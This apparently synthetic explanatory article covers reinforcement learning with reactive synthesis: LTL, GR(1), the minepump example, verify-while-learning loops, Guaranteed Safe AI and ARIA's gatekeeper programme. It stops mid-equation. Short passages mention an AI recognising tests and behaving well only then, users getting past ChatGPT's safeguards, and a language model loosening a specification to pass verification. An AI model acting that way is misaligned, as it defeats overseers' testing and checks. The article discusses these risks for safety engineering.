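# Combining reinforcement learning with reactive synthesis to keep learned policies verifiably correct in changing environments

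## Reinforcement learning, reactive synthesis and what each can guarantee

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error, adjusting its behaviour in response to numerical rewards for its actions. Reactive synthesis belongs to formal methods, the mathematical study of program correctness. A synthesis algorithm takes a logical description of required behaviour and constructs a controller that provably meets it for every input sequence the description allows.

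*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes the two fields as having opposite strengths and weaknesses. Reinforcement learning can handle large, poorly understood environments but doesn't guarantee that the learned policy is correct. Reactive synthesis provides that guarantee, but it needs an explicit, finite model of the environment and may have to search all of it. People who want to combine the two hope for an agent that keeps learning while a verifier checks what it has learned, including after the environment changes. How realistic this is depends on what each method can prove and under what assumptions.

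The "minepump" problem, a small example that researchers have used in various versions since the 1980s, helps explain most of this. Water seeps into a mine and a pump removes it. Methane seeps in too, and running the pump near methane risks an explosion. A controller reads a water sensor and a methane sensor and switches the pump on or off.

### Learning from reward

The usual setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process (MDP), a tuple $M=(S,s_0,A,P,R,\gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states, $s_0$ is the starting state and $A$ is the set of actions. $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the pump, a state could record the water level, the presence of methane and the price of electricity. The actions are "on" and "off",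 and the reward is minus the running cost, with a penalty for high water.

A policy $\pi$ gives a probability for each action in each state. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, and the value of a state is the average return from there onward:

$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots\,\big]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of a run that starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such runs, weighted by their probability.

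$Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same average when the agent first takes action $a$ and then follows $\pi$. An optimal policy has the highest possible value in every state.

Q-learning keeps a running estimate of $Q$ for the optimal policy. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and lands in $s'$, it updates

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right]$$

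The bracketed term is the difference between the old estimate and a new one based on one more step of experience, and $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The agent usually picks the action with the highest current estimate, with some random exploration, so the policy changes as the estimates change. A deep Q-network (DQN) stores the estimates in a neural network instead of a table.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the policy is a neural network. The agent runs this policy for a while, estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than average for its state, and makes the better ones more likely. PPO removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value in one update, because the estimates come from the old policy and become unreliable for a very different one.

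Q-learning with a table is proven to converge to the optimal values with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. This guarantee only concerns the limit, so the agent may cause any number of explosions while it learns. The optimal values are also averages, so even an optimal policy may risk an explosion. If an explosion carries a penalty of 100 points and a shortcut causes one with probability 1 in 1,000, the shortcut loses 0.1 points on average. The optimal policy will take it if it saves electricity worth half a point. Delgrange notes that the learning guarantees no longer hold with deep neural networks.

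### Stating requirements in temporal logic

Synthesis starts from a requirement that the controller cannot trade against anything else. The common language for such requirements is linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed for program verification in 1977. An LTL formula is true or false of one infinite run, meaning an endless sequence of states in each of which some propositions (say, highwater, methane and pump) are true and the rest false. To the ordinary connectives it adds operators about time:

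- $X\,p$ ("next"): $p$ holds at the next step.
- $G\,p$ ("always"): $p$ holds now and at every later step.
- $F\,p$ ("eventually"): $p$ holds now or at some later step.
- $p\,U\,q$ ("until"): $q$ holds now or later, and $p$ holds at every step before that.

Operators can be combined. For example, $GF\,p$ means $p$ holds infinitely often. Some specifications also use the past operator $Y$, where $Y\,p$ is true when $p$ held at the previous step.

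*Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) defines a safety property as one where every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can rescue, and a liveness property as one where every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. $G(\text{methane}\to X\neg\text{pump})$ is a safety property because if the pump runs in the step right after methane, no later step can undo the violation. $GF\,\neg\text{highwater}$ is a liveness property because even after a thousand steps of flooding, the water could still fall and stay low. A monitor reading a log can therefore catch a safety violation when it happens, but no finite log can prove a liveness violation.

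### Synthesis as a game

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church asked whether an algorithm could take a logical specification relating an endless stream of inputs to an endless stream of outputs, and produce a circuit that meets it. As Finkbeiner recounts in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969 by treating it as a game. In each round the environment player sets the inputs, then the system player sets the outputs. The system wins if the infinite run satisfies the specification. The environment player represents every possible input sequence, and need not stand for anything with intentions.

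A strategy for the system is a rule that chooses outputs based on the history so far and the latest inputs. It is winning if every run it can produce satisfies the specification. A specification is realizable if a winning strategy exists, and that strategy, written as a finite-state machine, is the controller. The winning region is the set of states from which the system has a winning strategy. If a specification is unrealizable, the environment has a winning strategy, called a counter-strategy, which an engineer can use to understand why the specification cannot be guaranteed.

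A specification is satisfiable if some run satisfies it, but realizable only if a controller can enforce it whatever the environment does. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs from Property Specifications*, recounts that around 1981 Wolper and Emerson each treated satisfiable specifications as realizable, which is correct only if the environment cooperates. If $r$ is a request from the environment and $g$ is a grant from the system, the formula $G(r\leftrightarrow X g)$ requires a grant exactly one step after each request. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop (2026), in *SemML 2.0*, use this formula as their example of a realizable specification, and the controller only has to remember the previous input. Many runs also satisfy the reversed formula, $G(g\leftrightarrow X r)$, but no controller can enforce it, because it would have to know the next request in advance, an ability Pnueli calls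 clairvoyance.

Pnueli and Roni Rosner gave the problem its modern form in 1988 and 1989, in which the system must satisfy an LTL specification whatever the environment does. They also showed that, in the worst case, synthesis takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The first exponential comes from translating the formula into a nondeterministic automaton that reads infinite runs. The second comes from making that automaton deterministic, which is necessary because each sequence of moves in the game must lead to a single position. For a formula of length $n$, the number of states can grow roughly like $2^{2^n}$, which is about four billion at $n=5$. Pnueli recalls that the result discouraged research on synthesis for a long time.

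Practical tools do better than the worst case suggests. Křetínský and colleagues, for instance, build the automaton piece by piece, use machine learning to guess which piece matters next, and stop once the part they have built is enough to determine the winner of the game. At SYNTCOMP 2025, the field's annual competition, the winning tool solved 1,297 of 1,586 problems within an hour each. Current tools still cannot solve some of the rest, and nobody can tell in advance from a formula's length whether they will solve it.

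### The GR(1) fragment

The other response to the cost is a smaller language. Generalized reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), allows only specifications of the form

$$\Big(\theta^e\wedge G\rho^e\wedge\bigwedge_{i=1}^m GF\,J_i^e\Big)\to\Big(\theta^s\wedge G\rho^s\wedge\bigwedge_{j=1}^n GF\,J_j^s\Big)$$

The left side states the assumptions about the environment, and the right side states the guarantees the system must provide. Each side has three parts: an initial condition $\theta$, a rule $\rho$ for how each step may lead to the next (safety), and conditions $J$ that must hold infinitely often (liveness). *Spectra* (2019) introduces a specification language built on this fragment, GR(1), and reports that it covers most of the well-known LTL specification patterns.

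The algorithm of Bloem and colleagues repeatedly computes the states from which the system can force the next state into a given set $Z$, meaning that for every input the assumptions allow, some output that the guarantees allow leads into $Z$. It repeats this operation in three nested loops. The innermost loop finds states from which the system can either make progress towards its current goal $J_j^s$ or stay forever where some assumption $J_i^e$ is false. The middle loop ensures that progress takes finitely many steps. The outer loop ensures that after reaching each goal the system can go on to the next, and keep cycling through the goals. The computation takes on the order of $mnN^2$ operations, where $N$ is the number of states. This is polynomial in $N$, but exponential in the number of Boolean variables, because each extra variable doubles $N$. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis*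 (2024) describes the saving as a drop in complexity from doubly to singly exponential in the number of propositions, and polynomial only when that number is fixed.

A requirement written as an implication is true whenever its left side is false, so a literal reading would let a controller break a guarantee today if the environment was bound to break an assumption tomorrow. GR(1) tools therefore use a stricter reading, strict realizability, under which the system must follow its step rule for as long as the environment has followed its own. The system can still win by preventing a liveness assumption from coming true, as the innermost loop shows, so the controller may not reach the goals the engineer wanted.

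### Building, checking and probability

Synthesis builds a controller, while model checking checks whether every run of an existing controller with the environment model satisfies the formula. If a run violates the formula, the model checker returns it as a counterexample. For LTL, model checking can be done in polynomial space, whereas synthesis requires doubly exponential time.

Recent work exploits this gap by generating candidate controllers and then checking them. In *Natural Synthesis* (2026), a language model writes a controller as a circuit, and a model checker tests it and returns a counterexample if it fails. On the same 1,586 competition problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 at the first attempt and 1,467 after two rounds of counterexamples, well above the best dedicated tool. If a specification is unrealizable, the language model writes an environment strategy instead, which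 the checker also tests. The guarantee comes entirely from the checker and doesn't depend on how the language model produced its answer.

The guarantees so far have been worst-case, meaning that they cover every move the environment model permits. An MDP assigns probabilities to those moves, which lets us calculate how likely a run is to satisfy the formula. The two kinds of answer can differ. For example, a violation probability of 0.001 per step gives a 63% chance of at least one violation over 1,000 independent steps, whereas a worst-case safety guarantee rules out the violation entirely.

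Worst-case analysis can be too pessimistic about liveness. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, simulate a mine in which methane, once present, clears with probability 1/4 at each step. A worst-case analysis that doesn't assume methane clears has to allow for it staying forever, even though in the simulation it eventually clears with probability 1. The chance that it lasts even 20 more steps is $0.75^{20}$, about 0.3%.

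### The minepump, worked through

Georgescu and colleagues write the pump problem as a GR(1) specification. The environment controls *highwater* and *methane*, the system controls *pump*, and there are two guarantees and two assumptions:

- Guarantee 1: $G(\text{highwater}\to X\,\text{pump})$. After high water, the pump runs at the next step.
- Guarantee 2: $G(\text{methane}\to X\,\neg\text{pump})$. After methane, the pump is off at the next step.
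- Assumption 1: $G((Y\,\text{pump}\wedge\text{pump})\to X\,\neg\text{highwater})$. Two consecutive steps of pumping clear the high water.
- Assumption 2: $G(\neg\text{highwater}\vee\neg\text{methane})$. High water and methane never coincide.

The two guarantees fix the next pump setting from the current readings:

| High water now | Methane now | Pump at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | either |
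| yes | no | on |
| no | yes | off |
| yes | yes | both on and off: impossible |

The search for the winning region starts with all eight combinations of the three variables and discards those from which the system has no legal next move. This removes the two with both high water and methane, leaving six. The system has a legal move from each of the six, and assumption 2 forbids the environment from moving to either discarded state, so a second pass removes nothing and these six states are the winning region. The strategy follows from the table: the system switches the pump on after high water, switches it off after methane, and otherwise leaves it off. The specification also permits pumping when there is neither high water nor methane, so a shield (a component that blocks only actions from which the specification could no longer be met) would leave that choice to a learning agent.

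Without assumption 2, the environment can begin with high water and methane together, and the system loses by the next step. A controller that is already running can't protect itself by pumping continuously. Under assumption 1, this stops high water from returning, but the environment can still send methane alone. Guarantee 2 then forces the pump off, assumption 1 stops applying, and the environment can raise both signals. No state is permanently safe, so the winning region is empty and the system has no winning strategy without assumption 2.

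Assumption 1 is not used to prove the two guarantees, but it matters for the liveness goal that high water always eventually clears. Under both assumptions, high water lasts at most three consecutive steps, because the pump starts one step after high water appears and clears it in two. Georgescu and colleagues say this goal is unrealizable under the original assumptions because the environment can keep methane present forever. This looks like a mistake, since under assumption 2 there is no high water to clear when methane is permanent. Their argument does hold without assumption 2, and it then makes sense to add their further assumption that methane is infinitely often absent for two consecutive steps.

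### What "verifiably correct" means

A correctness proof establishes that every run the controller can produce within the environment model satisfies the specification. Whether the specification describes the intended behaviour, and whether the model resembles the mine, must be checked separately.

The minepump shows both gaps. Suppose high water appears at one step and methane at the next. Guarantee 1 requires the controller to run the pump at the second step, even though the sensor reports methane. This is correct behaviour, because guarantee 2 applies only to the step after methane. An engineer who noticed this might instead require that the pump never run while methane is present, $G\,\neg(\text{methane}\wedge\text{pump})$. Together with guarantee 1, that requirement is unrealizable, because the environment can produce high water and then methane, and no controller can then satisfy both.

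When an assumption in the model fails, the construction of Bloem and colleagues no longer constrains the controller. The controller's step rule is an implication: if the current state is in the winning region and the environment's move obeys its rule, then the controller responds according to the strategy. If either condition is false, any output satisfies the step rule. Georgescu and colleagues tested the original strategy in simulation, first where high water and methane never coincided and then where they sometimes did. The strategy complied in every episode of the first kind and in none of the second. Their scoring no longer required pumping after high water if methane was also present, so the failures must have been cases of pumping after methane, the more dangerous error. An unconstrained DQN agent broke the rules in every episode of both kinds but earned more reward than the strategy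 in the second (about −672 against −821).

Assumption 2 was made "for simplicity", and assumptions are apparently often chosen for convenience. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, 2026) warns that engineers may choose assumptions mainly to make a specification realizable, with less concern for whether they describe the real environment. The proof is then valid, but it depends on assumptions that nobody checked against that environment.

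Not every change in the environment has this effect. If methane became ten times as frequent but still never coincided with high water, the proof for the pump would still hold, because it doesn't depend on frequencies. A probability bound computed from the old frequencies might no longer hold and would need to be recomputed from new data.

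## How the learner, the environment model and the verifier form one loop

Recomputing a probability bound after the environment changes takes new data, an updated model and another run of the verifier. Whether that happens in time depends on how the designers order learning, modelling and verification. Delgrange's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse and must never collide with workers or other robots. In LTL, the task is roughly $F\,\text{delivered}\wedge G\,\neg\text{collision}$.

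### Three orders of work

The simplest order is to train first and verify afterwards. Engineers train the robot until it delivers well, then run a model checker on the finished policy and a model of the warehouse. The resulting certificate covers only that policy in that model. If forklifts later start using the main corridor, the certificate still covers only the old traffic pattern, and the procedure has no step that triggers a new check. If the robot retrains on the new traffic, the engineers must verify the new policy from the start. Delgrange calls this order "conceptually unsatisfactory and computationally brittle" for agents that have to keep adapting.

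The agent can also learn within constraints that are synthesised first. A synthesis algorithm computes a shield from a model of the warehouse, and this shield protects the robot even during training. If the environment changes in a way the model allows for, such as a new delivery point, the constraints stay valid and the agent can relearn within them. But if a forklift is in a corridor where the model has none, the shield may permit a move that causes a collision. Delgrange objects that existing methods of this kind need an accurate, explicit model of everything relevant to safety, need fully known and differentiable dynamics, or don't scale to large environments.

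The third option is to interleave learning and verification. The agent learns the environment model along with the policy, and the verifier reruns as both change. A change in traffic still invalidates the old proof, but the new data alter the model, the next check gives a different result, and the loop can withdraw the certificate.

### The loop step by step

Delgrange describes the cycle in prose and a diagram. As a procedure it looks roughly like this:

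1. **Act.** The agent follows its current certified policy and explores only where the verifier allows it.
2. **Record.** It stores each state, action, reward and next state.
3. **Update.** It refits the environment model to the data and proposes a new policy.
4. **Measure.** It estimates how far the model's predictions are from what actually happened.
5. **Verify.** The verifier checks the proposed policy on the model, allowing for the measured error.
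6. **Respond.** Depending on the verdict, the loop accepts the policy, rejects or restricts it, or asks for data or a finer model. Then it returns to step 1.

The error from step 4 carries over into step 5. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) assume that the model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step. A policy that provably meets an $n$-step specification in the model then meets it in reality with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For $\varepsilon=0.001$, this bound is about 90% over 100 steps, and it falls as runs get longer.

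The same reasoning works when the verifier returns a probability instead of a proof. Let $p$ be the probability of a violation within $n$ steps in the model, and let $e=1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. The real probability then lies between $p-e$ and $p+e$. If the specification tolerates a violation probability of at most $\delta$, there are three possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
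| Satisfied with margin | $p+e\le\delta$ | Accept the policy |
| Violated, with a counterexample | $p-e>\delta$ | Reject the policy, or block the actions that cause the violations |
| Undecided | anything else | Collect data or refine the model, and keep to a safe fallback meanwhile |

Suppose a warehouse robot is allowed a 5% chance of collision per 100-step delivery. The model estimates 2%, and $\varepsilon=0.0001$ makes the error $e$ about 1%, so the true probability is at most 3% and the verifier accepts the policy. When the traffic shifts, the model's estimate rises to 4%, and $e$ doubles to 2% because much of the old data no longer applies. The true probability could now be anywhere from 2% to 6%, so the result is inconclusive. After more deliveries the estimate settles at 6.5% with an error of 1%, and the verifier rejects the policy. Its counterexample is a set of runs whose combined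 probability exceeds the limit. If most of these runs pass through one crossing, closing it to the robot at busy times may bring the probability under the limit. If no policy passes verification, someone has to relax the specification or change the warehouse.

The loop always reacts late to a change in the environment because it needs data to detect one. If forklifts used to cross the robot's path once in 1,000 steps and now cross twice in 1,000, detecting the increase with reasonable confidence takes roughly 10,000 steps of data, and the robot works under an outdated certificate until then. The error estimate also comes from a finite sample, so it holds only at a stated confidence level. A loop that issues 100 certificates at 99% confidence each may well issue a wrong one, unless the required confidence for each check rises with the number of checks.

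### Delgrange's agenda

Delgrange's paper in the Blue Sky Ideas track of AAMAS 2026, a conference on autonomous agents, gives the fullest account of the interleaved order. It is a research agenda with no experiments. Delgrange calls the proposed agents "RL-Synthesizers" because they would treat learning itself as a synthesis problem. In each cycle, the agent would improve a predictive model, strengthen a simplified symbolic version of it that a verifier can process, and test its own behaviour against the specification.

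One of the agenda's four components is a reward that the agent derives from the specification, so that earning more reward means satisfying the specification better. Another is verification during learning, in which the verifier rejects risky policy updates and directs exploration elsewhere when the warehouse traffic shifts and the safety margin drops. Delgrange would build this on safe policy improvement, which accepts a new policy only if it is no worse than the old one in every model that fits the data.

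The third component is calibration, in which the agent keeps re-estimating the model's error as its behaviour changes. In Delgrange's example, a robot trained mostly in the main corridor finds a shortcut that could earn a high reward. The learned model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts that the robot has never encountered drive there. The model's average error can still be tiny, because almost none of the data come from the shortcut. The $\varepsilon$ in the calculation above has to hold wherever the new policy goes, so the verifier must treat the shortcut as uncertified. Driving through the shortcut to collect the missing data would expose the robot to the risk it is trying to measure. Delgrange assumes that the agent can at least simulate the environment, which removes the danger but only helps if the simulator includes the forklifts.

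The last component handles situations that neither the model nor the specification anticipated. When a corridor is blocked, for example, a language model revises the specification and writes a new environment model as a program, which the verifier checks before the robot plans with it. This looks like the riskiest part of the design, because passing verification means little if the language model can loosen the specification whenever a plan fails. The language model would therefore have to be prevented from changing some requirements, such as avoiding collisions.

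Delgrange also wants the learned model to carry over from task to task. Such a "foundation world model" would record how reliable each part is, and the agent could reuse verified pieces to build behaviour for new tasks.

The paper cites evidence for individual parts of this loop and acknowledges several limitations. Learning from LTL objectives is intractable in general. Safe policy improvement needs a lot of data and works mainly for small, tabular problems with a fixed dataset. Current estimates of model error are conservative and often assume that the agent's behaviour stays the same, but a learning agent's behaviour changes. The programs that language models write may be inconsistent, repeated verification may be too slow, and small drifts in the environment model or the specification may compound.

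### The same design in AI safety

Delgrange places the loop alongside recent proposals for safe AI, including *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. In that paper, Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of high-risk AI systems to provide quantitative safety guarantees, at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power plants. Their proposal uses a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

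Their main argument is that testing can't provide this. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Testing also relies on deployment resembling the test. A self-driving car might complete a million miles safely, then become more dangerous as human drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. An advanced AI system could recognise the test and behave well only during it. A proof over all inputs covers those the testers didn't try, but it still depends on the world model.

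Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models from level 0 (none) to level 5, where the specification holds in every possible world. A neural network that simulates the world as a black box is at level 1, and a model fully audited by human experts is at level 3. Delgrange's learned model would probably start near the bottom of this scale, and measuring its error is a way to compensate for that.

The two proposals differ most in what happens after the environment changes. Delgrange's agent keeps learning. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the deployed system for signs that the world model is inaccurate and, if they appear, handing control to a simpler backup that brings the system to a safe state. (Switching off is not always safe, as with a car in traffic.) They also suggest certifying a system for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or stop. Neither measure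 interferes with learning, and a backup controller is a natural choice when the verdict is undecided.

### The objection about the real world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified the Perseverance lander's software before it landed on Mars in 2021, which ruled out certain bugs but did not prove that the landing would succeed or that every transistor in the computer would work. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis Dickson cites attributes only about 20% of the risk to software. Dickson adds that the most worrying AI threats involve human bodies and minds, which nobody can model precisely. In 2022, a leading simulation of a single minimal cell covered 20 minutes of the cell's life. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*,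 similarly argues that the three-part design's guarantees depend on whether the world model matches reality.

A co-author of the original proposal accepts, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that the model only has to be sound, not exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will be below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. If the model allows for everything the real system might do, and more, then whatever is safe in the model is safe in reality. Runtime monitoring can catch some of the remaining mistakes. The co-author also rightly rejects Dickson's claim that the proposal promises failure rates of zero, since Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly include probability bounds.

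But soundness is harder to establish than the reply suggests, because observations can reveal gaps in a model but can't prove that it is complete. Making the model more permissive makes it more cautious, but can also leave the controller with no winning strategy, as happens in the minepump when the model allows high water and methane to coincide.

How much this matters depends on the specification. In the comments on Dickson's post, Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, argues that engineers can design systems so that their safety is provable. A commenter replies that one can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but not that its harmless-looking requests never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server. Avoiding warehouse collisions is more like the motor example, because a collision is easy to define and happens in a bounded place. Dickson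 accepts that we may get guarantees about rough approximations over short periods, which could be useful for a robot that re-verifies regularly.

### Where the programme stands in 2026

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan, from early 2024, was to use frontier AI to run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its outputs.

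ARIA has since cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised machine learning. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The new director sets out the revised plan in a programme thesis of May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that the £18 million now goes to modelling and verification tools, and that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely.

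ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems, although the first-round projects will run to completion. It is instead spending £22 million on eight projects that use AI to prove the security of widely used software and hardware. This approach has good precedent. Ammann points to an earlier American programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter.

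ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and doesn't mention doubts about modelling the physical world. But its new projects focus on the kind of system where even Dickson accepts that proofs work. Ammann still hopes to move on to physical systems as the tools mature. These include systems that combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup, with a certificate for the whole system. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

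## Turning a logical specification into a reward the agent can learn from

To learn the warehouse task, $F\,\text{delivered}\wedge G\,\neg\text{collision}$, the agent needs a reward. A fixed penalty for collisions would let it accept collisions in exchange for deliveries, like the pump policy that risks an explosion to save electricity. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual alternative, which is to translate the formula into an automaton, combine the automaton with the MDP, attach rewards to the combined model, and run an ordinary algorithm such as Q-learning. The first two steps are mechanical, and most of the difficulty is in choosing the rewards.

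### From formula to automaton

The automaton is a small finite-state machine that reads which propositions are true at each step and tracks progress. The delivery task needs three states: $q_0$ (not yet delivered), $q_1$ (delivered) and $q_2$ (collided).

| Current state | Next, after a collision | Next, after a delivery without collision | Next, otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_0$ | $q_2$ | $q_1$ | $q_0$ |
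| $q_1$ | $q_2$ | $q_1$ | $q_1$ |
| $q_2$ | $q_2$ | $q_2$ | $q_2$ |

A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. Here the only accepting state is $q_1$. A run without a delivery never reaches it, and a run with a collision eventually stays in $q_2$ forever, so the automaton accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula.

This automaton is deterministic, meaning each reading leads to exactly one next state. Some formulas have no deterministic Büchi automaton. For example, $FG\,\text{docked}$ requires the robot to dock eventually and stay docked, and it has no such automaton because the readings so far cannot show whether the robot will leave again. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) handles this by guessing when the robot has docked for good. It waits in its first part, then at some moment jumps, without reading any input,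 to a deterministic second part that accepts only if the robot is docked at every step from then on. If the robot leaves again, that attempt fails.

### Combining the automaton with the MDP

The robot's position doesn't reveal whether it has already delivered, so a policy based on position alone may not be enough. The product MDP solves this by pairing each MDP state $s$ with an automaton state $q$. If $L(s')$ is the set of propositions true in $s'$ and $\delta$ is the automaton's transition rule, then

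$$P^\otimes\big((s',q')\mid(s,q),a\big)=\begin{cases}P(s'\mid s,a)&\text{if }q'=\delta(q,L(s'))\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Combining a warehouse's 400 positions with a three-state automaton gives 1,200 product states, each a pair of a position and an automaton state. The automaton state records all the history the task requires, so the policy can choose an action from the current pair alone. If the automaton is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA), its jump becomes an extra action, and the agent learns when to take it.

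As Jackermeier and Abate (2024) note in *DeepLTL*, nobody has to build this product explicitly. The program stores the current automaton state and updates it after each step. This works even when $P$ is unknown, but the labels must be correct. If the collision sensor misses a light bump, the automaton stays in $q_1$ and the agent keeps collecting reward.

### Paying the reward

The simplest scheme pays 1 for every transition into an accepting state and 0 for all others. With a discount factor below 1, this can favour the wrong policy. Suppose the robot parks safely after delivering and earns 1 at every later step. A route that succeeds with probability $p$ after $k$ steps is then worth $p\gamma^k$, up to a constant factor:

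| Route | Steps | Chance of success | Score at $\gamma=0.99$ | Score at $\gamma=0.9999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, past the forklifts | 10 | 95% | 0.86 | 0.949 |
| Long, along the wall | 100 | 100% | 0.37 | 0.990 |

The long route satisfies the specification with certainty, but the agent prefers it only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.9994. That threshold depends on the routes and the collision risk, which the agent doesn't know in advance. Alur and colleagues (2021) prove more generally that, even for "eventually reach $b$", no discounted reward gives the right optimal policy for every set of transition probabilities. This holds even if the reward can depend on the whole history.

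*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reduces the penalty for delay by using two discount factors, with the one that applies outside accepting states closer to 1. If both factors are close enough to 1, an optimal policy maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. How close they must be again depends on the unknown probabilities.

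Another option is to maximise the long-run average reward per step, which takes no account of delays. This requires a reward machine, a finite-state machine whose rewards depend on its own state and the latest transition. The three-state automaton with its rewards is one example. An engineer can also write a reward machine directly or have a language model generate it.

In *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, Le and colleagues (2024) use the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once to show why a reward machine's memory matters. If rewards depend only on the current transition, a car that visits once and then drives elsewhere forever has the same long-run average reward as a car that never visits. A machine that counts visits can give a reward of 1 per step only while the count is exactly one. They prove that a suitable machine exists for every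 LTL formula, and that engineers can construct it without knowing the transition probabilities. The limit to finite-horizon properties that *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) attributes to reward machines applies to machines that only recognise finite patterns, but not to machines with long-run average rewards.

### A guarantee for unknown MDPs

In *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees* (Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues, 2019), the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, which transitions are possible, or where the labelled objects will appear. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton (LDBA) may have several accepting sets, and the run must keep visiting all of them. The agent earns a reward for visiting one and can't earn it there again until it has visited the others.

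According to their theorems, if some policy satisfies the formula with positive probability, the reward-maximising policy satisfies it with the highest possible probability. Q-learning converges to that policy in the limit. Alur and colleagues (2021) object that a fixed reward for accepting states doesn't always preserve the optimum when $\gamma<1$, as with the two routes. Hasanbeig and colleagues answer a similar criticism by pointing out that their method learns in episodes and allows $\gamma=1$.

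This answer seems to preserve only half of the guarantee. Without discounting, any policy with a positive chance of success has infinite expected reward, so a policy that succeeds 60% of the time scores the same as one that always succeeds. Limiting episode length makes the total finite, but then a policy that succeeds 60% of the time and visits the accepting sets twice as often earns more than a slower policy that always succeeds.

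In their first experiment, a robot on a 10 × 10 grid had to visit one target, keep returning to a second target and to a user, and always avoid obstacles. The LDBA had 5 states, whereas the older kind of deterministic automaton needed 11. After 260,000 episodes, or about half an hour, the learned policy satisfied the formula with probability 1. They then made 20% of the robot's actions random, and the satisfaction probability of every policy fell to 0, because each trip between the second target and the user now carried some risk of hitting an obstacle and the formula requires infinitely many trips. The algorithm still returned the policy that came closest to satisfying the formula, measured by the number of accepting sets it reached.

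### Why no finite sample settles "always"

The same collapse happens in the simpler case where an action fails with probability $p$ at each step. The chance of no failure in $n$ steps is $(1-p)^n$, which stays at 1 if $p=0$ and tends to 0 as $n$ grows for any fixed $p>0$. The probability of always staying safe is therefore either 1 or 0.

Suppose the robot has completed 10,000 steps without a failure. This was certain if $p=0$ and had a 90% chance of happening if $p$ is 1 in 100,000, so the clean record barely distinguishes the two cases. More data lowers the failure rate that could have gone unnoticed, but never to zero. A change in the environment can be just as small. If one forklift per 100,000 steps starts crossing a corridor that used to be empty, the verdict on an unchanged policy flips from 1 to 0, probably long before the change is detectable in the data.

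Researchers state the problem in terms of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which an algorithm must find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum with probability at least $1-\delta$, using a number of samples that depends only on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, the formula and the size of the MDP. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is efficiently learnable in this sense only if the first $H$ steps of a run, for some fixed $H$, always determine whether the run satisfies it. "Safe for the next 100 steps" meets this condition, but "always safe" and "eventually delivered" do not.

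Their proof uses two environments that look the same at first. The agent starts in a state with two actions. One leads to the goal with probability $p$, the other leads to a trap with probability $p$, and otherwise the agent stays where it is. The two environments differ only in which action is the good one. Until the agent has left the starting state at least once, it can only guess. The chance of seeing no exit in $N$ samples is at least $(1-p)^N$, so the agent needs

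$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

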